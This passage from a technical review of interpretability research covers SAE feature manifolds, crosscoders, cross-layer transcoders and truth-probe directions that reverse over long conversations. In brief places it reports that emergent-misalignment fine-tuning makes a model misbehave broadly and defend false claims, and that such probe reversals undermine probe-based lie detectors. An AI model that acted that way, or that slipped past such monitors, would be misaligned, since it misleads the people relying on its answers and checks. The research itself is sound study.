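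Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. SAEs with about four active latents captured the shapes best. Fewer active latents led to shattering, and more led to dilution. They then tested five SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. None represented the manifolds compactly, since all needed many more latents than the manifolds had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents covered a decade and others were active on years with the same last digit.

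Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several known faults of SAEs:

- Dictionaries trained with different seeds disagree because there are many equally good ways to tile the same curve.
- Steering with one latent is unreliable because a push in a straight line leaves the curve.
- Automatic labels are often poor because a single tile means little without the others.

The first explanation fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents together cover much the same part of activation space in every run. It would also explain feature splitting, because a larger dictionary can use finer tiles. But Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how much of the instability comes from curves. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found responded mainly to surface details such as fragments of words, which don't obviously lie on a curve. Curvature also doesn't explain absorption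 in Chanin and colleagues' toy example, where every feature was a straight line.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble tiled manifolds by grouping latents according to which ones tend to turn on together or exclude one another. This recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a new one for measurement error in scientific text. Grouping latents by similar directions, as Engels's team had done, did not separate the known groups, so the earlier search may have missed other curves. The new method isn't reliable either, because some latents belong to several manifolds.

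### A ring or seven spokes?

All these methods draw a smooth curve through a limited number of points, and the model may not use the parts between them. Two results seemed to show that it does for the weekdays. Engels's team found that in Mistral "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday on the circle, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a closed curve through the seven days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and moved activations along it. The model's answer shifted smoothly from one day to the next. When they moved activations in a straight line across the middle instead, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours.

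Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim challenged both results in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026). They point out that layer 28 is close to the output, where a gradual change in the activation leads almost directly to a gradual change in the probabilities. When they moved activations around the curve at layer 2 instead, the output changed in steps, barely moving near each day and changing rapidly between days.

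They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. Earlier work had found that this sensitivity is low around activations that normally occur and high elsewhere. The map for the days of the week had seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each day, which extended beyond the circle like the spokes of a wheel.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for anything that might fill the arcs between the days. They tried the time of day, which is also Olah's test, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. Later hours moved the activation towards the next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the weekday plane.

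Changing the activations gave the same result. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the direction for early and late, which lies outside the circle, changed the predicted hour by between one and two hours.

Another candidate was uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The activation stayed near one of the spokes, rather than falling partway between the two days, and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. When the two days were equally likely, the activation was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the sentence was definite.

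Finally, the researchers took nearly 50,000 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day of the week. The activations for each day were widely scattered. To remove the effect of the surrounding text, they ended each excerpt with each day in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This left seven separate clusters, and the scatter within a day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius.

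The time-of-day evidence is the strongest because it tests continuity in its most natural sense. The sensitivity map is harder to interpret, because nobody fully understands why such regions exist and part of the pattern comes from the output scores for the names of the days. A weaker pattern remained when the researchers excluded those scores. They also note that the week is especially likely to show separate states, because people have only seven names for its days.

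### Do seven separate states save the strong LRH?

If the arcs between weekdays are empty, a defender of the strong LRH can describe the weekdays as seven atomic features in the same plane, each with its own direction. On this description, distance from the centre represents how definite the day is, which fits Olah's requirement that scaling a feature should change its strength but not its meaning.

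Separate linear features can also form a circle, so the circular arrangement is consistent with this description. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained a small network to compress lists of which words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Every word had its own direction by design, yet the directions for the twelve months formed a circle. Months that are close in the calendar tend to appear with the same words, and the network saved space by giving them similar directions. In a simpler test with 12 features, the circle disappeared once the network had enough room.

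The seven atoms are not independent, however. In the plane, the arrow for Monday plus the arrow for Wednesday is (0.78, 0.97), which points in the same direction as the arrow for Tuesday and is about 1.25 times as long. If a model added the two days there, the result would be indistinguishable from a strong Tuesday. The code works because only one day is normally active at a time, so the atoms behave like the seven values of one variable. This is compatible with superposition, which also relies on few features being active together. A catalogue that listed the seven atoms separately would still leave out that they belong together and come in a certain order.

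The weekday circle is therefore a poor counterexample to the strong LRH because it has only seven discrete states, but the same argument does not work for the character count. Counts are whole numbers, so each of the 150 could have its own atom, but the model does not keep neighbouring counts clearly apart. Probes for the count are off by about five characters, and the latents overlap. The attention head also aligns all the counts with their line widths in a single rotation, whereas a list of atoms would need a separate rule for each pair of count and width. Much the same applies to the circles that Llama uses for addition. Nobody has yet mapped the sensitivity between neighbouring values on these shapes, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

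Language models therefore very probably have some features that are not single directions, even if we leave out the weekdays, but we don't yet know whether the vast majority are single directions. Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds "ubiquitous", but they chose most of their example concepts, such as age and temperature, because those concepts vary continuously. Engels's team searched without choosing concepts in advance and found only a few clear cases, though their method may miss many others.

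## Can one feature be spread across several layers?

The weekday circle and the character-count curve each lie in the activations of a single layer. SAEs and most probes also examine one layer at a time, but the same feature can turn up in many layers of a transformer. This can happen in three ways:

- One layer computes the feature, and the residual stream carries it forward in the same direction.
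- The feature stays in the stream, but its direction changes from layer to layer. Researchers call this feature drift.
- Several layers each compute part of the feature, and no layer computes all of it. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition.

Carrying a feature forward takes no extra computation, because the residual stream keeps what each layer adds. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents French text. If no later layer writes to the first coordinate, a probe trained at one layer will work at every later layer.

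A feature's direction drifts when a layer reads the feature and writes it again in another direction. Suppose the feature for French text starts as (1, 0). If the layer adds (0, 1) whenever the text is French, the direction becomes (1, 1), 45 degrees from the original, and a probe along (1, 0) still reads 1. If the layer adds (−1, 1) instead, the direction becomes (0, 1), and the same probe reads 0 even though the model still represents French.

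As an example of joint construction, imagine a network with only two neurons for detecting cats, cars and trees. One neuron, in layer 10, responds to cats and cars, and writes (1, 0) to two unused coordinates of the stream. The other, in layer 11, responds to cats and trees, and writes (0, 1) to the same coordinates.

| Present in the input | After layer 10 | After layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
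| Car | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Tree | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

After layer 11, a neuron that adds the two coordinates, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU responds only to cats. As with superposition in one layer, this works only if the features are sparse, because a car and a tree together also give (1, 1). Between the two layers, these coordinates don't distinguish cats from cars, so an SAE trained on them at that point could find only a "cat or car" latent.

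### Why neighbouring layers can work in parallel

Leaving attention aside, two successive layers M₁ and M₂ turn an activation x into

y = x + M₁(x) + M₂(x + M₁(x))

The second layer's input includes the first layer's output. If that output makes little difference to what the second layer computes, then

y ≈ x + M₁(x) + M₂(x)

and the two layers act like a single layer with twice as many neurons. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, call such layers "almost parallel branches". They think it may be natural for a model to split a computation between layers when it has more layers than the computation has steps.

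Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, tested the approximation on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They gave both layers in a pair the same input and added their outputs. Doing this for successive pairs from layer 4 to layer 29, without retraining, raised the model's perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1. A perplexity of 6.2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 had a similar effect, but shuffling the early layers or the last two did much more harm.

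Calvo González and colleagues conclude that many middle layers work at the same level of abstraction. But the rise in perplexity is large enough to show that these layers use one another's outputs to some extent. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) similarly finds that middle layers are fairly uniform but not redundant. *No Free Swap* (2026) warns that two layers with very similar activations may still compute different functions that happen to agree on typical inputs.

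These results show only that layers could build features jointly. Even if two layers can run in parallel, a particular feature may come entirely from one of them.

### One dictionary for all the layers

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder to look for features that span layers. It resembles an SAE, but each latent reads from and writes to several layers. The strength of one latent is

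f = ReLU(e₁ · a₁ + e₂ · a₂ + e₃ · a₃ + … + b)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations for the same token at each layer, e₁, e₂ and so on are the directions the latent reads along, and b is a constant. The latent also has a separate writing direction for each layer. The crosscoder rebuilds the activation at layer l as

âₗ = cₗ + the sum of f × dₗ over all latents

where dₗ is the latent's writing direction at that layer and cₗ is a fixed offset. The loss adds up the squared errors at every layer and a sparsity penalty, which for each latent is

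λ f (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + ‖d₃‖ + …)

A latent therefore has one strength but a separate direction in each layer. The crosscoder treats directions in different layers as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs, so it can track a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer. Earlier work by Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all the layers, which required a feature to keep the same direction throughout.

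Lindsey and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show what this saves. Features 1 and 2 are present in five successive layers. The MLPs in the third and fourth of these layers combine them into feature 3, which is then present in the last three. Separate SAEs, one for each layer, would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents. A diagram of how these latents affect one another would need 14 arrows, ten of which would show only that a feature persists into the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would need three latents and two arrows, from features 1 and 2 to feature 3.

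The shorter description is easier to read, but it doesn't show that the model computes feature 3 in two stages. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causes and effects in such a description probably differ from those in the model.

### What the 18-layer experiment found

The team trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers must share a lot of information that separate SAEs have to learn repeatedly.

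However, each crosscoder latent takes more computation to train because it reads from and writes to all 18 layers. Training a crosscoder with a million latents takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with a million latents each. When large amounts of computation were used, the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss. But it had a clear advantage when the team counted active latents across the whole model, since one crosscoder latent can replace a copy in every layer.

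Most latents had their longest writing direction at one layer and shorter ones before and after it. The length sometimes fell suddenly but often fell gradually, and many latents wrote substantially to most or all layers. The team also limited each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed steadily as the window widened from one layer to all of them, so no width stood out as the natural span of a feature.

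The writing directions were much more similar from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. One latent persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the residual stream does not simply pass these features along unchanged. A second experiment suggests how the drift occurs. It compared the stream before an MLP layer with that layer's output. Many features appeared in both, but often in quite different directions, as though the MLP had copied them from one direction to another.

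The gradual growth of many latents is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but a model could also compute a feature fully in one layer and amplify it in the next. Lindsey and colleagues therefore say that more work is needed to confirm that layers build a feature together, ideally work that traces the computation itself. For instance, one could remove the first layer's contribution from the second layer's input. If the second layer still made the same contribution to the feature, that would show the two layers were working in parallel.

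### Latents that read from only two layers

A crosscoder latent that writes to many layers may still depend on only a few. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this at eight points in the residual streams of four small models. They summarised each latent with a score they call coherence:

coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / (the largest of the eight)

The score is 1 if everything comes from one layer and 8 if all the layers matter equally. The researchers calculated it in two ways. For norm coherence, S is the length of the latent's writing direction at a layer. For functional coherence, S is the average fractional change in the latent's strength when that layer's activation is replaced with zeros at the crosscoder's input. If removing one layer switches a latent off, removing a second halves its strength, and removing any other layer has no effect, its functional coherence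 is (1 + 0.5) / 1 = 1.5.

For a standard crosscoder trained on Pythia 410M, norm coherence averaged above 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. So the lengths that Lindsey and colleagues examined are a poor guide to how many layers a latent depends on.

Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn cross-layer features. That conclusion may be too strong, because the two scores measure different things. If the residual stream carries a feature through eight layers, a latent can read it at one layer and correctly write it to all eight. Its functional coherence would be 1 even though the feature is present in all eight layers. A low score is stronger evidence of failure for features that several layers build jointly, since reading only one of those layers would miss part of the feature.

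Their new design, the fmxcoder, makes two changes:

- It builds the weights for every latent and layer from a small set of shared components. An ordinary crosscoder learns the weights for each layer independently, so nothing ties a latent's role at one layer to its role at the next. In the new design, each weight comes from multiplying three small matrices, one each for the latent, the layer and the position in the activation vector, and adding up the diagonal of the result.
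- It randomly hides layers during training. Each layer's activation has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced with zeros, but the fmxcoder must still rebuild the original activations at every layer. A latent that reads from only one layer therefore fails on about one token in 20.

With both changes, average functional coherence roughly doubled. Latents that depended on many layers tended to represent concepts, such as US states and cities, while those that depended on one tended to detect digits or punctuation. Based on GPT-4o-mini's judgments, the fmxcoders had 3 to 13 times as many latents with a shared meaning as standard crosscoders, although the researchers note that GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable at this task.

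They also tested how well latents could classify text by properties such as topic, sentiment and programming language. The scores below are averages over six tasks, on a scale where 100 means no missed cases and no false alarms:

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared components only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
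| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The shared components account for all of the improvement in classification scores, but they did not increase functional coherence on their own. Hiding layers during training increased coherence but lowered the scores. The better scores are therefore not evidence that features span many layers. The higher coherence is not evidence of this either, because the training penalises latents that rely on one layer, regardless of how the model represents features.

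The fmxcoders also reduced reconstruction error by 25 to 50 per cent compared with standard crosscoders, although separate SAEs still did better on Gemma 2. Each result comes from a single training run. Demou and colleagues say it is well documented that several MLPs build some features in parallel, but for this they cite the crosscoder study, which treats joint construction as only one possible explanation.

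### Cross-layer transcoders

Crosscoders describe what the layers contain. To describe how a model computes its answer, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Like an ordinary transcoder, a CLT predicts the outputs of MLP layers. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

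predicted output of MLP l = (writing from latents at layer 1) + … + (writing from latents at layer l)

Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions produces a substitute model that is easier to read. When a CLT with 10 million latents was used this way in an 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test covered only prompts where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still put the match rate for complete replacement at about 50 per cent.

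To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute so that it matches the original model exactly. They fix the attention patterns and the rescaling between layers at their original values, then add back whatever the CLT failed to predict. They can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to one token instead of another, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model.

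CLTs make the paths through these graphs much shorter. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders at each layer. When the model was given Zagreb and Croatia as a pair and had to find the counterpart of Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which every latent represented Copenhagen. The CLT replaced them all with latents at the first layer.

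### When the graph leaves out a step

In the same example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two kinds of latent reinforced each other. The CLT graph did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really works this way, the CLT misrepresents it. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for agreement between the substitute's mechanism and the model's.

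The training objective can reward this kind of omission. For a latent with strength f, the sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* is

λ tanh(c × ‖d‖ × f)

where c is a constant and ‖d‖ is the combined length of the latent's writing directions at all layers. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent costs about λ however many layers it writes to.

Suppose one MLP turns "Copenhagen" into "Denmark" and a later one turns "Denmark" into "Danish". A faithful CLT would use a Copenhagen latent at the first MLP and a Denmark latent at the second, for a penalty of about 2λ. But the Copenhagen latent could also write "Danish" directly to the second MLP's output, which would be just as accurate on this input and reduce the penalty to about λ. The graph would then show no link from Denmark to Danish. If someone removed "Denmark" from the stream between the two MLPs, the real model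 would lose "Danish" but the graph would predict no change.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a small logical network whose true mechanism is known, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) could rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps, and that commonly used sparsity penalties encouraged this. In real language models, it also found cases where CLTs and separate transcoders implied very different mechanisms for the same behaviour. The evidence from language models is preliminary because nobody knows the true mechanism in those cases.

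Separate transcoders can be unfaithful too. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using one neuron per number for positive values and another for negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns the same solution. When Olah made 5 per cent of the training inputs the same list, three 1s followed by zeros, the transcoder learned an extra latent for it. This let the transcoder use one active latent instead of three, although the original layer processes that list like any other. Training the transcoder to also match how the layer responds to small input changes largely solved the problem in this example.

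Olah points out that the stakes are higher for transcoders than for SAEs. A transcoder describes a computation, so it can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons and then fail on unfamiliar inputs. An SAE only describes what an activation contains, and that description can be accurate even if it is inconvenient. Shabalin and Piotrowski's result adds to the worry about transcoders, because most of the agreement between separate transcoders and the real MLPs came from latents that copied single neurons.

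The correction terms guarantee an exact match on the chosen prompt, so that match is no evidence of faithfulness. A better test is to change some latents and compare the effects in the substitute and the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but that the differences grew considerably over further layers. One latent's influence on another in the graph also predicted reasonably well how switching off the first would affect the second, with a rank correlation of 0.72. These graphs are useful for suggesting mechanisms, but each step needs its own test, especially when it spans many layers.

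Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, an independent replication, compared a CLT with a mechanism that researchers had already worked out in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model tends to continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The CLT had clearly relevant latents, including some that were active just before larger numbers in a sequence. But the most influential latent for the answer 18 mostly promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. The latents therefore divided up the comparison differently from the neurons.

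Another approach is to break up the model's weights instead of its activations. Shi and colleagues describe a test on a four-layer language model in which the number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, even as the researchers varied the number available eightfold. In transcoders, including CLTs, the number of latents in use grew with dictionary size. The stable count resembles the convergence that Smith suggested looking for, but it doesn't show that each run found the same components. Removing some combinations of components that the method had marked as unimportant also changed the output drastically.

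### Does the strong LRH survive within one layer?

Cross-layer superposition is not a direct counterexample to the strong LRH. A layer can compute only with the activations that reach it, so any feature it uses must be readable from those activations, even if several earlier layers built it. In the cat example, the stream after layer 11 has a direction for cats, and an SAE at that point could find it without information about which layers contributed to it.

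This is a bigger problem for the monosemanticity assumption. After layer 10, the only available direction stands for "cat or car", and its purpose becomes clear only once layer 11 has added its part. A dictionary trained on activations after layer 10 could correctly find this direction and still get a poor interpretability score, as with Smith's loop counter. The same applies to dictionaries trained on the output of one MLP layer, which may contain only one part of a feature that several layers build together.

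A defender of the strong feature hypothesis could instead join the activations of all the layers into one long vector and look for directions there. A crosscoder effectively does this, and each of its latents is an atom in the larger space. But one reason to expect linear features was that a neuron can read a direction in a single step, and no neuron receives the activations of all the layers at once. The calculations of how many features fit into a layer don't automatically apply to the joined vector either, and Shi and colleagues found no published limit for features spread across layers.

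Researchers also need to be careful when they use single-layer results to describe a whole model. If they add up the latents from every layer's SAE, they count a persistent feature many times. Failing to find a feature at one layer doesn't show that the model lacks it, because the model may not finish computing it until a later layer. And because feature directions drift across layers, a probe or steering vector that works at one layer may fail at another, even if both layers represent the same feature.

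## Does a feature keep its meaning as the context changes?

Training a dictionary on a single layer avoids the problem of directions that drift between layers. But researchers still assume that a direction means the same thing in every text whenever they give a latent one label and apply it wherever the latent is active.

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith doubts that a feature keeps its meaning as the context changes. Paraphrasing Wittgenstein, he argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which can differ from one context to another. His example comes from his work on how Pythia models handle relative clauses. In "the keys that the man lost are", the verb has to agree with "keys", not "man". Several SAE latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But the texts that most strongly activated these latents suggested something narrower,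 so a researcher who labelled them from those texts alone would have missed their role in the grammar.

Smith mentions the case only briefly and gives no measurements. One could also say that such a latent has a fixed, narrow meaning, such as "plural noun in a legal document", and that the grammar circuit uses only the plural part. To choose between these descriptions, researchers need to compare, across many contexts, what a latent responds to with what it does.

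### One latent, many contexts

Sometimes a feature's label is wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" that was active mainly after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", and not on the word "coffee" by itself. Another coffee latent responded to the word in any context. The first latent may still have a stable meaning that a better label would describe.

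Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found latents that are harder to relabel. They studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many of these latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. In one text, one latent of a pair seemed to track facts about a casino and the other the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two seemed to track healthcare and a press conference.

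To test this, Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of a pair and asked a language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the judge found only 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. These latents may work like registers in a computer processor, which hold different contents at different times. If so, what they stand for depends on the rest of the text, and like Smith's loop counter, they would violate the monosemanticity assumption but not the strong LRH. However, Sun and colleagues could not rule out that each latent stands for one general property too abstract for anyone to name.

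Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured more directly how the model uses a latent. They removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's score for every possible next token changed. Removing the latent always changes the activation along the same direction, but later layers can turn that change into different effects on the scores. One of their measures is the average cosine similarity between the effects in different contexts. It is 1 if removing the latent always pushes the scores the same way, and close to 0 if the effects are unrelated.

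They compared two kinds of latent in Gemma 2 2B. "Value-like" latents help the model recall stored facts, such as which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" latents are active when the model has to use something from the prompt, for example by finding an earlier copy of a phrase and repeating the word that followed it. The model relies on the pointer-like latents. In one task, where the prompt assigned labels to sets of trigger words, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 94 per cent on average when nine other latents that were similarly active were removed instead.

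Few latents of either kind had one consistent effect. The effects of value-like latents more often stayed within a few dimensions, while those of pointer-like latents mostly spread across many. This makes steering with them harder, but it doesn't show that their meaning changes. A latent whose job is always "repeat the word that came next" will promote different words in different prompts. If meaning is use, we have to decide whether "use" refers to the job or to its effect on the output.

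### Conversations that reverse a factuality direction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied a direction that appeared to represent whether an answer is factual. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", once with each answer, and recorded the activation on the token "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe on these activations, and it found a direction that separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

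They summarised the separation on a set of questions as

margin = the sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer)

If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are −1 and 2, it subtracts 3. A negative margin therefore means that the probe tends to score the incorrect answer higher than the correct one.

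Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative within three turns, and a direction for ethical answers reversed too. This suggested that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which normally matches the facts. They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, labeling both according to the facts. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would fail on the opposite-day examples.

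The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two conversations as though Gemma had written them, although it had not. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Over each conversation, the margin stayed positive for generic questions but became negative for questions about the topic. The chakras conversation is the better test because its questions have less disputable answers than questions such as whether the model has conscious experiences.

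Several variations suggest that the role the model plays is important:

- When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the result was similar.
- In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn.
- When the model had merely written a story, the effect was much weaker. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the margin very little, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more.
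- After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the margin for chakra questions much of the way back.

The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4B version showed little change. The difference might be an effect of size itself, or the smallest model may just be worse at using a long context.

Lampinen and colleagues also recorded how often the 27B model answered correctly. These figures describe its behaviour, not its activations:

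| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The model's answers and the margin often changed together, but not always. On opposite day, the model got most questions about general facts wrong, but the new probe could still separate correct answers from incorrect ones. After the model criticised its answers about chakras, the margin for general facts fell, but the model still answered 94.8 per cent of those questions correctly.

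The researchers also steered the model with a direction fitted to the token before the answer. With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to say "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, it made the model more likely to say "no". For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation, so a direction that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

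### Did the direction change, or did the answers move?

The direction may have changed its meaning, representing factuality at the start of the conversation and something else by the end. Or it may have kept one meaning throughout, and the answers moved along it as the model took on a role. In that case, it never represented factuality itself. It might have represented "true according to the current speaker", which matches the facts as long as the speaker is an ordinary assistant.

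The generic questions favour a constant meaning. If the direction had come to represent something else, the scores for generic facts should have changed too. A direction that always represents what the speaker takes to be true could leave those scores unchanged, because a character who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. This meaning also explains why the margin swung back and forth in the argument and why stories had less effect, since the author of a story doesn't assert what happens in it. The opposite-day control can't exclude this explanation, because someone playing opposite day knows the truth and says the reverse. The direction would therefore pass the control and still reverse when the speaker sincerely says something false.

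Lampinen and colleagues favour role-playing as an explanation over a deeper change in the model's knowledge or beliefs. Even so, anyone who labelled the direction "factual" would be misreading it by the end of the conversation, which is a problem for lie detectors built on such probes.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the activations and observe the effects. They could take a claim unrelated to the conversation, push its activation towards the "false" end of the direction, and check whether the model stops using the claim in later reasoning. If the push has the same effect before and after the conversation, the direction has probably kept its meaning. They could also train a new probe at the end of the conversation, using both generic questions and questions the character gets wrong, and test it on other topics. If the probe still separated true answers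 from false ones, the model would be representing the facts separately from the role.

The existing steering result does not show whether the direction changed its meaning or later layers turned the same information into the opposite answer. It also concerns a different direction from the one in the main experiments. Those experiments measured activations only after an answer was in place, so they cannot easily show whether the model uses the factuality direction at all. Lampinen and colleagues add that they tested only a few conversations and concepts, that asking a question may itself change the model's role, and that they do not know what mechanism causes the reversals.

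Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, come closest to the missing experiment. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters, such as Darwin, and tested false claims the character would have believed, for example that light travels through an invisible "aether". They calibrated their truth probe so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones scored 1. After each kind of training, they fitted a new probe to the changed model, so they could tell whether a claim had moved along the truth direction or the direction itself had rotated.

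They compared three kinds of training. The first used 300 answers written in character. The second, Open Character Training, trained the model more thoroughly on a written description of a character's voice and worldview. The third produced "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. They also had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and counted how often it stood by the claim.

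| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | False claims defended | Cosine similarity of old and new truth directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 0.82 |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 0.40 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 0.58 |

The score for emergent misalignment comes from claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. Simple training on in-character answers made the model identify itself as the character 98 per cent of the time but barely changed the scores of the character's false beliefs. The other two methods moved the claims and rotated the direction, so both explanations can be partly right.

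Prompting the model to play a character also had little effect on which statements the probe classified as true, which is hard to reconcile with the reversals in Gemma. A description of Darwin may have less influence than a long conversation in which the model appears to have made the claims itself. The models and probes also differed, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is instead of whether it is true. Fitting new probes before and after the chakras conversation would allow a more direct comparison.

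A model may also have more than one truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have both a general truth direction and domain-specific ones, and that the domain-specific ones work better for steering. If so, a probe trained on science questions might learn a mixture of the general direction and a science-specific one, which would work less well for spiritual claims. But this would not by itself explain why the scores for those claims reverse during a conversation.

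### Why SAEs treat every token separately

SAEs are poorly suited to studying such changes because they look at one token at a time. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that their training objective amounts to an assumption about language. The sparsity penalty for a whole text is the sum of the penalties R for its tokens. Minimising a loss is equivalent to maximising exp(−loss), which one can interpret as a probability. The part that comes from the penalty is

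exp(−λ(R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …)) = exp(−λR₁) × exp(−λR₂) × exp(−λR₃) × …

Probabilities multiply like this when events are independent. The objective therefore assumes in advance that the latents active on one token are independent of those active on the next. It also assumes that the fifth token of a text needs about as many latents as the five-hundredth.

Real activations don't behave this way. Lubana and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions along which activations vary at each position, and found that it rose steadily through the text. They also tried to rebuild each activation as a combination of earlier ones, and found that those from the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of its variance. Some of this is automatic, since any 500 vectors can span 500 dimensions, and random ones would account for about 22 per cent in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2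 2B's residual stream. The rest reflects how much of an activation carries over from the context.

When activations vary along more dimensions than an SAE has active latents, the SAE has to use different latents even for points close together. This can also cause the shattering that Bhalla and colleagues found on curved features.

Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each activation into two parts:

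activation = predictable part + novel part

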